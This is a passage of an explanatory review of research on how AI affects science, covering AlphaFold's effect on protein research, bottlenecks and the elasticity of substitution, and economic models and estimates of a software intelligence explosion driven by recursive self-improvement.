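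A biologist who uses a neural network will probably cite computer science as well as biology. A measure based on unusual combinations of earlier work can count that as novel even if the biology is routine, so some of the extra creativity may only reflect the use of the tool. In an earlier study of health science, Bianchini and colleagues used a stricter measure of new combinations and found neural-network papers less novel than others. Whether such papers appear more or less novel seems to depend on the field, the period and the definition of novelty.

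The creativity study also compares papers whose authors chose to use AI with papers whose authors did not. It includes only papers old enough to have a ten-year citation score, so the sample must lean toward work older than today's AI systems.

Ding and colleagues could be right about individual papers and Hao and colleagues right about science as a whole, because many laboratories might each make the same new combination.

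Citations are also hard to interpret because they partly reflect who wrote the paper. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, studied papers outside computer science from institutions with a record in AI research. Papers that cited AI research generally received more citations over five years. Senior scientists gained more than junior ones from citing any AI research at all, while junior scientists gained more from citing it heavily. The proportional gains were largest at institutions with a moderate level of AI expertise, not at the leading ones. Some of the gain for senior scientists may come from readers noticing a well-known name moving into a fashionable area.

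AI may also affect the direction of science by influencing which projects get funded. Ding and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that AI-assisted proposals to the NIH were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. If AI caused both differences, the funding system would be rewarding scientists for becoming more conventional. But applicants choose whether to use AI, so the differences may instead arise because those with safe projects or more grant-writing experience use it more.

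### AlphaFold

The most convincing evidence comes from structural biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps explain what the protein does and how a drug might attach to it. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In July 2021 alone, it gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures, while scientists had determined about 130,000 by experiment since the 1970s.

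*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins instead of researchers because everyone got the structure predictions at the same time. About 8 percent of the proteins in a major curated database already had an experimental structure, so the predictions added little for them but provided new information about the rest. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and counted the papers about each one, leaving out papers that only reported a structure.

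Proteins with a known structure started with 9 to 18 times as many papers as those without one, so Hill and Stein assumed that, without the release, the number of papers would have changed by the same percentage in both groups, not by the same amount. The two groups followed similar trends before the release.

After the release, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. It rose in five of the six largest categories of research, including work on what proteins do and how they relate to disease. When Hill and Stein counted a protein as solved if even a loosely similar one had a known structure, the increase fell to between 7 and 17 percent. They also compared very short proteins just above and below the minimum length for which AlphaFold made predictions. Those with predictions again attracted more research,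 but this estimate is extremely imprecise, and for 2024 it is compatible with anything from a twofold to a two-hundredfold increase.

Citations give mixed evidence of AlphaFold's role. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 percent more often than papers on solved proteins did, as one would expect if the predictions were responsible. But only about 2 percent of all protein papers cited them. A 35 percent rise means that roughly a quarter of the 2024 papers on previously unsolved proteins are extra, which is many times the share that cite AlphaFold. Hill and Stein suggest that many scientists use the predictions without citing them. That is likely, but the size of the effect remains less certain than its direction.

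Like Williams's comparison between genes, a comparison between proteins can't separate new research from research that scientists moved from the other group. The increase is therefore stronger evidence that AlphaFold changed the direction of research than that it sped up discovery overall.

Scientists kept determining protein structures by experiment after AlphaFold could predict them. They deposited experimental structures in the public archive at about the same rate as before, and Hill and Stein found that most of those deposited near the end of their data came from experiments begun after AlphaFold's release. One reason is that the predictions aren't fully reliable. In a comparison that Hill and Stein cite, about 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were significantly out of position. Another reason is that proteins change shape when they bind to a drug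 or another protein, and AlphaFold2 typically predicts just one shape.

AlphaFold made it easier to determine protein structures by experiment. In the most common method, scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and reconstruct its shape from the resulting pattern. The reconstruction is quicker if they can start from the structure of a similar protein, but unusual proteins used to have no such structure available. By the end of the study period, AlphaFold's prediction was the starting point in more than half of the reported cases where no similar experimental structure existed.

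Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that experimental work on proteins narrowed after AlphaFold's release. They measured how much of each of 530,495 proteins AlphaFold could predict with high confidence, then compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones before and after the release. For proteins it could predict confidently in full, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41 percent and repeat studies of proteins already in the archive rose by 64 percent, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. New first structures tended to be of proteins close to known ones, and structures with entirely new folds became less common. Scientists were learning more about how familiar proteins move and bind to other molecules, but less about unfamiliar protein families.

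The 41 percent figure compares proteins with one another, so it can be consistent with a flat total if laboratories moved their effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. It is harder to reconcile with a 2026 study by Qian, cited by Hill and Stein, which found that structural biologists moved away from well-predicted proteins. AlphaFold's predictions are also better for proteins with well-studied relatives, and research on those proteins might have developed differently even without AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans adjust for several such differences, but their result is less secure than Hill and Stein's.

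AI prediction of protein structures can broaden one kind of research while narrowing another. A biologist who wants to know what a protein does can start from its predicted shape, which makes unfamiliar proteins easier to study. But the prediction also gives much of the answer to someone who was going to determine that shape by experiment, so the experiment is worth less. This narrowing could matter later because prediction systems are trained on experimental structures. If scientists stop determining unusual structures, future systems will have less to learn from in the areas where they are weakest.

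The selection problem affects the AlphaFold studies less than it affects comparisons of AI users. The breakthrough surprised most scientists, so they could not have chosen which proteins lacked a structure in 2021 in anticipation of it. But the results apply to one tool in one field with unusually good data. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes gains from AI that differ between biology, which is rich in data, and physics, where there are few anomalies to learn from. The gains also differ by stage of research, with strong tools for design and subtler ones for coming up with questions.

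### Where paper counts stop measuring discovery

Yu (2026) tracked structural biologists and found that AlphaFold2 did not change how many papers they published. However, their new projects received 10 percent more citations, their publications in high-impact journals rose by 4 percent, and they moved away from their earlier lines of research. Counting papers alone would miss these effects. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as others to incorporate AlphaFold successfully, so the gap in citations widened.

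That finding is another reason to distrust the threefold difference in output between AI users and everyone else. It also shows that paper counts can miss a real change. The AlphaFold database held more than 200 million predicted structures by 2022, the largest addition ever made to the supply of protein structures. Yet it adds very little to a count of publications, and the organization that hosts it asks users to cite just three papers.

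Paper counts can also overstate progress. Language models help with writing, coding and reviewing earlier research, so scientists can produce more papers from the same findings. Once papers take less effort to write, their number no longer indicates how much work or knowledge went into them. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth borrows a comparison between producing more papers and adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. Extra papers may only add to the backlog of results that someone still has to read, check and use.

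A better test is whether the result lets other people do something they couldn't do before. One early sign would be more experiments checking whether potential drugs bind to proteins whose structures were newly predicted. Hill and Stein found no increase in these experiments in the three years after AlphaFold's release, even though papers about the same proteins had multiplied. The estimate is noisy, partly because only 1 percent of the proteins in their sample had any such experiments, and it leaves out work that drug companies keep private.

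A shortage of promising proteins is unlikely to be the reason. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that as many as 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets and that approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of them. But before a company looks for a drug, it needs to know what the protein does and whether it contributes to a disease. A predicted shape isn't enough to establish either, so biologists have to run long experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking the newly predicted proteins to disease did increase sharply toward the end of the period, so drug research may follow.

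## How bottlenecks limit the gain from faster research tools

After AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, biologists still need to run long experiments. These experiments are a bottleneck task, a step that nobody can yet speed up or replace and that limits the speed of the whole research process. A faster tool can also have less effect than expected because discoveries get harder to make as a field advances.

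### Ideas are getting harder to find

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that gives the growth of knowledge from research inputs and the knowledge people already have. The economist Charles Jones uses this form:

New knowledge per year = α × S^λ × A^φ

A is the existing stock of knowledge, which economists usually measure by its results, such as productivity or the number of transistors on a chip. S is research effort, and α is a scaling constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much output rises with effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, but if it is lower, they produce less than that because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is positive if existing knowledge makes the next discovery easier and negative if the easy discoveries are running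 out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, α × S^λ × A^(φ−1). If λ and φ both equal 1, the growth rate is αS, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever. Many models of economic growth assume this.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity for computer chips, defined as the growth rate divided by research effort. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's law. To measure research effort, they divided the industry's research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. By 2014 that number was 18 times as high as in 1971, yet chips were improving at the same percentage rate. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18,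 a decline of 6.8 percent a year, or a halving every 10.3 years.

The factor depends on which research spending is counted. It drops to 8 if each company's research is weighted by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, and rises to 347 for Intel alone. The Intel figure mostly reflects the company's growth, since Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

Research productivity also fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, as research effort rose 23-fold and the economy's productivity growth slowed.

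Part of the decline comes from defining progress as a growth rate. Going from one million transistors to two million counts as the same progress as going from one billion to two billion, so a team that added the same number every year would seem to be getting worse. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title would ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve.

By these figures, a tool that doubled every semiconductor researcher's output would make up for about ten years of declining research productivity.

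The boost from such a tool would also fade. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets λ at 1 and φ at −2, based on the published version of Bloom's study. With those values, keeping the growth rate steady requires research effort to rise eightfold every time knowledge doubles. A tool that permanently doubled research effort would double growth at first. Unless the tool kept improving, growth would then drift back to its old rate as researchers used up the easier ideas, leaving knowledge about 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

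### Research as many tasks

The equation above treats research effort as a single quantity, but most tools speed up only some parts of the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, divides the production of goods and ideas into many tasks, with machines gradually taking over more of them. Growth could in principle become explosive if AI did all the tasks in both kinds of production. Until then, the tasks that are essential and hard to improve limit growth, however good machines become at the others.

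How much those tasks limit growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. More precisely, it is the percentage by which a laboratory increases the ratio of one task to another when the relative cost of the first falls by 1 percent.

At an elasticity of zero, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, just as a bicycle factory can't use extra wheels without extra frames. At an elasticity of one, a laboratory can always get more done by adding more of the faster task. For example, a chemist might get more out of a fixed number of experiments by simulating more molecules. Between zero and one, extra simulations still help, but the number of experiments caps the total gain.

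### Ninety percent of the work, twenty times faster

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, 90 of them on tasks that an AI tool can make 20 times faster. If doing more of these tasks cannot reduce the need for the others, the 90 days shrink to 4.5 and the other 10 stay the same. The project now takes 14.5 days, so it is about 6.9 times faster, not 20. Even if the automated tasks took no time, 10 days would remain, so no improvement to the tool could make the project more than ten times faster. Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law.

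Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a formula that covers other elasticities. If s is the share of research spending that goes to the tasks in question, and k is how many times more productive they become, it can be written as:

Speed-up = [s × k^−(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of exactly one, this becomes k^s. For the example, that is 20^0.9, or about 14.8.

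| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up when 90 percent of the work goes 20 times faster | Ceiling as that work becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 9.3 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 14.8 | None |

If a tool makes the work 20 times faster, the choice of elasticity changes the estimated gain by about a factor of two. The choice matters far more if the tool makes the work almost instant, so forecasts about extremely capable AI depend heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to measure.

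Extending a tool to new tasks often helps more than improving it at the old ones. With an elasticity of zero, doubling the tool's speed from 20 to 40 raises the overall gain from 6.9 to 8.2. Keeping the speed at 20 but extending the tool to half of the remaining ten days raises the gain to 10.3, which is above the old ceiling.

The 90 percent must be a share of the project's time or money, not of its number of steps. If a tool does nine of ten steps but the tenth takes half the time, the project can't go twice as fast. The share must also be measured before the tool is introduced. Afterward, the automated tasks take only 4.5 of the 14.5 days, or 31 percent, and using that figure would badly underestimate how much time the tool had already saved.

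The calculation also assumes that people can change jobs. If 90 of a laboratory's 100 staff do the work that the tool speeds up and 10 do the rest, the laboratory has to move 59 of the 90 to the remaining tasks to get the full 6.9-fold gain. If none of them has the skills, and the elasticity is zero, the laboratory makes no more discoveries than before, because the same ten people still limit its output, though it may save money on the other 90.

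### How strong the bottlenecks are

Benjamin Jones thinks bottlenecks in research are strong. He cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical elasticity of about 0.5. The study used differences in the people on research teams, so it is indirect evidence about what happens when machines improve.

He also suggests asking whether progress exploded the last time an important task became vastly easier. Inverting a large matrix, a step in statistical analysis, would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but research in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

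About a third of research spending goes to things other than labor. If all of these things became infinitely productive and the elasticity were 0.5, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But they include buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes. If AI could do only half of the tasks that this third of spending pays for, research would go 1.44 times as fast. Jones points out that even gains this modest would matter if they spread through the whole economy. Productivity growth of 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8 percent would make people nearly 50 times as rich after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

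The gains are much larger if AI also takes over work that people now do. With the same elasticity, research could speed up at most fourfold if AI took over a quarter of human research tasks, ninefold if it took over half, and 225-fold if it took over 90 percent. These upper limits assume that every machine in the laboratory has become infinitely productive.

Jones therefore expects the gain to vary widely by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, a sufficiently capable AI could make progress many times faster. In drug development or particle physics, the need for experiments would keep the gain modest. New tools can also create new work for people. Bronwyn Hall, commenting on Jones's paper, notes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do much of the important work there.

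AI may also make research depend more on equipment. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson estimated the idea production function for two problems in computer vision. They found that capital, chiefly computing power, had a notably larger share in this research than in research generally. A larger capital share can speed progress because a company can usually buy computers faster than train scientists, though computing power may then become the bottleneck.

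### Weak links in the wider economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole American economy. They call the slow tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most studies of how easily machines can replace workers find an elasticity below one, and one review puts the average at 0.3. Because those studies include the effect of firms automating new tasks, which makes substitution look easier, Jones and Tonetti treat the studies' estimates as upper limits.

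They also cite the share of business income that goes to computers, which peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to about 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. This decline is what we would expect if the elasticity of substitution is low, because people spend a smaller share of their money on a task when it becomes very cheap but can't replace other tasks.

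In one model, if AI becomes infinitely productive at the mental work that accounts for a third of the economy, GDP rises by less than a fifth. This result depends on the assumption that the people and equipment AI replaces do not move to other work. If all of them did, and were just as productive there, Benjamin Jones's formula would give a gain of nearly 80 percent. In practice, the gain would probably fall between the two.

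For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti modeled a feedback loop in which automation helps produce ideas and new ideas make more automation possible. They calibrated it in two ways, meaning that they chose its parameters to match two different historical records:

| | AI continues past patterns | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Historical model | US private business | US computer industry |
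| How much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2 percent a year | 4.2 percent a year |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent in 2075 | Nearly 10 percent in 2040 |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so the result suggests that growth would speed up until some limit outside the model stopped it.

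If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. But in the version based on private business, this outcome can't be distinguished from full automation for about 75 years. Economic data from the next few decades may therefore not show whether the last tasks can ever be automated.

The numbers are preliminary, and one important input, the share of tasks that machines have taken over, rests on weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and rate how automated each one was in different years. ChatGPT's estimate for private business was 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation advanced at half that rate, the estimated advantage of machines over people could shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year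 to 0.1.

The model also uses a single automation process for goods and research, so it can't represent AI automating its own development well before it automates hospitals or farms. Bazzichi and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

Weak links delay the benefits of AI more reliably than they delay the harms. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that they may even bring the risks sooner, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering would leave most of the economy's bottlenecks in place, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

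### When people and organizations set the pace

A discovery still has to get through companies, regulators and professions before it affects people's lives. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. The essay announces a new research organization that will study such bottlenecks.

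They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their position differs from simple skepticism. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which described even technologies that important as "normal."

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They object to ending the discussion there, and want researchers to ask which parts of drug testing could safely go faster, for example by replacing some experiments with computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change. On this view, the length of a clinical trial is partly a choice, so a forecast that treats it as fixed could be too pessimistic.

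AI research has fewer of these frictions than medicine or construction. A drug company has to recruit patients and wait to see how they respond, and a builder needs permits, materials and crews. An AI developer can start using its own new tool as soon as it works, usually without outside approval, and can often test a change to its software within hours. The delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe are therefore better evidence about how soon AI will change hospitals than about how soon it will change AI laboratories.

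Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to measure progress toward it, but they have doubts about the research tasks that remain. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If people still have to choose the questions and judge the results, that work corresponds to the ten days left over in the 100-day project. But a rejected paper from one generation of models is weak evidence about what the next can do, so the amount of work left for people needs to be measured often.

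Even very fast AI research would not necessarily make the economy grow quickly. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck," in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow industries then hold back the whole economy. AI capabilities could therefore advance a long way before national statistics clearly showed the effect, and weak economic growth would not show that AI research was slow.

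## When the tool improves itself

AI research differs from other research because its product can take over some of the work on the next version, whereas a better microscope still needs a biologist to look through it. Because an AI system is software, its developer can also copy it. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 automated researchers. If it finds a way to halve the computing power each one needs, the same chips can run 2,000. It could also use the gain to make the 1,000 more capable. Either way, the company gets more research labor without hiring anyone or buying hardware.

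In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." The argument has a gap, because each better machine may be harder to improve on than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even full automation of AI research might not produce an explosion if ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short.

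### The feedback condition

The idea production function can express both effects. For AI software, researchers usually write it as:

New efficiency per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a model does on given chips. R is research effort, and δ (delta) is a scaling constant. As before, λ determines how much output rises with effort. The exponent β (beta) equals 1 − φ in the earlier version and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

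Growth rate = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), which is A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio of the two is called the returns to software research:

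r = λ / β

Growth speeds up when r exceeds 1. To keep growth steady while efficiency doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r). Doubling efficiency also doubles effective research effort. If r is 1.2, effort only has to rise by a factor of 1.78, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.8, it has to rise by a factor of 2.38, so growth slows. The values that Jones and Tonetti use for the American economy imply an r of only one third.

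Researchers call this kind of self-sustaining acceleration, driven by software alone, a software intelligence explosion. Despite the name, it would take years to run away if r were only slightly above 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and β is 0.5. Each doubling then takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before if λ is 0.6, and about 1.07 times as long if λ is 0.4.

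| Total gain in efficiency | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | Steady growth (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 2.9 years |
| About 1,000-fold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| About a million-fold | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |

In the first case, the pace of progress takes 3.7 years to double. Each later doubling is shorter, and all of them together take about seven and a half years. The equation then gives infinite efficiency, so some limit outside it must stop the process earlier. The three cases look much alike for the first two or three years, and the data might be too noisy to tell them apart. With a higher r, the series is much shorter, taking about 20 months when r is 2 (λ = 1 and β = 0.5).

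Even if r is below 1, and so too low for an explosion, a company could still see a large speed-up. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten in the case where λ is 0.4, the first doubling of efficiency would take 2.4 months instead of six. Growth would then slow, but efficiency would rise ten-thousandfold over about four years before the pace fell back to one doubling every six months.

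Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that such an explosion has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate their ratio, r, from historical data. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the two terms in the growth equation must have offset each other, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled five times, r would be 1.2.

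Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in 2025 and arrived at a range of 1 to 4. At Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and co-authors (2024) had estimated r for computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added estimates for computer vision and language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these figures and made a new estimate:

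| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and co-authors | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

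Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges run from below 1 to above it. The highest central estimate also depends heavily on how Ho and Whitfill measured research effort. They counted published papers on language models, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by work in computer vision.

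Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's inputs. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models rose about threefold. With computing power given two-thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. That puts r at 0.96, half the estimate from papers. This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI built on, so if academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r is higher.

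The growth rate of efficiency is just as uncertain. Economists and AI researchers call this growth algorithmic progress when it comes from better methods. It is hard to measure because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. Researchers usually infer it from the part of a model's improvement that extra computing power does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues list existing estimates of 3-fold a year for pretraining alone, and 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole development process. Ho and co-authors put it at about 6-fold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Another estimate is just 1.5-fold for pretraining small models.

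These differences are large enough to decide the question:

| Efficiency gain per year | r if research effort grows 2.4-fold a year | r if it grows threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The two growth rates should come from the same period, though. If efficiency grew sixfold in a year when AI was already adding a lot of research labor, counting only the human staff would overstate r.

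### If people still do part of the work

The condition so far assumes that AI does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of it, but their share keeps shrinking. An explosion is still possible, but AI must take over new tasks fast enough and also become more efficient fast enough at the tasks it already does. Otherwise the human part becomes the bottleneck, or the company only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Faster progress on one condition can't make up for falling short on the other.

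Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each requirement, and both must exceed 1. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. The return on taking over tasks is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli bases this return on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of the longest tasks that models can complete about half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work left to people.

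The 60 percent figure comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, so it is wrong if research at AI companies has a different mix of task lengths. It also assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI, but choosing which question to study may be hard for other reasons.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew the inputs at random from the range of published estimates. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. More reliably, efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

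Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power needed to run automated researchers. It leaves out the computing power they would need for experiments.

### Whether experiments would hold AI research back

Automated researchers may propose a thousand changes overnight, but those changes have to be tested on a fixed number of chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this limit the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, with the rest going to the final training of its models.

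How serious the problem is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require in each case:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labor's share of research > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

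With an elasticity above 1, clever researchers can make up for missing experiments, and the original condition, r above 1, still applies. At exactly 1, extra labor always helps, but only in proportion to its share. If that share is one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, r has to exceed 3, and none of the central estimates is that high. Below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many automated researchers there are. Growth could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

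They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace labor with computing power, it will buy much more computing power per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. In their first version, a 1 percent rise in relative wages went with a 2.58 percent rise in research computing power per employee. At that elasticity, the two inputs are strong substitutes and an explosion is plausible.

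The second version counts experiments near the size of a company's largest models instead of raw computing power, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

The two versions give different results because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it, as they would if it could replace labor. But their largest models grew so fast that an experiment with a model near that size became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still shifted their spending toward computing power, which suggests they couldn't do without those experiments.

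Neither estimate is solid, since both rest on 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing power differently, although the data are also consistent with a value of 1.

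Even a low elasticity can allow a large speed-up before chips become the limit, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how low the elasticity is. Davidson calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. At 0.5, the typical value that Ahmadpoor and Jones found across scientific fields, the same formula gives a maximum speed-up of only 2 times if labor and computing power start with equal weight.

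Researchers could also get more out of each chip by running smaller experiments. If the results of an experiment at a thousandth of full size hold for the largest models, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but a growing one might, if AI systems kept getting better at predicting the results for large models from small experiments.

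Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a broader case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that much of a researcher's job takes more than pure reasoning, including the ability to act independently and keep track of a long project. In their view, by the time AI can do the whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs, and automating those would be worth more. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a response to their post, they also note that research and development has contributed only about 20 percent of past growth in labor productivity.

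This is a good reason to expect most of AI's economic value to come from outside research. It is a weaker argument about AI progress, because an AI company can gain a great deal by automating part of its own work and has the chips and staff to start there.

### Methods that work only at large scale

A fixed supply of chips could also slow progress in training methods if it kept the largest training runs from growing. Some improvements to these methods bring large gains in big models but do little for small ones. Gundlach and co-authors, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale.

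Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the training methods and T the computing power used for training, and suppose capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because further improvements in methods help only if the training run is larger.

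They reply that researchers may have found methods for large models because they were building large models. With a fixed number of chips, companies would have reason to look for methods that work at smaller scale, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods remain undiscovered, so past data can't show how much this would help.

Automated researchers may also run out of easy improvements. In July 2026 METR reported testing AI agents on a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work on the contest costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Their results come from a single run on one narrow problem, and newer models may do better. Even so, the results show how a large supply of AI labor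 can contribute less than its size suggests.

### Which links in the loop have become stronger

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole loop in September 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure AI capability. They multiplied three quantities:

- the returns to research, which they set at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year
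- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index
- the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which is roughly 6.5

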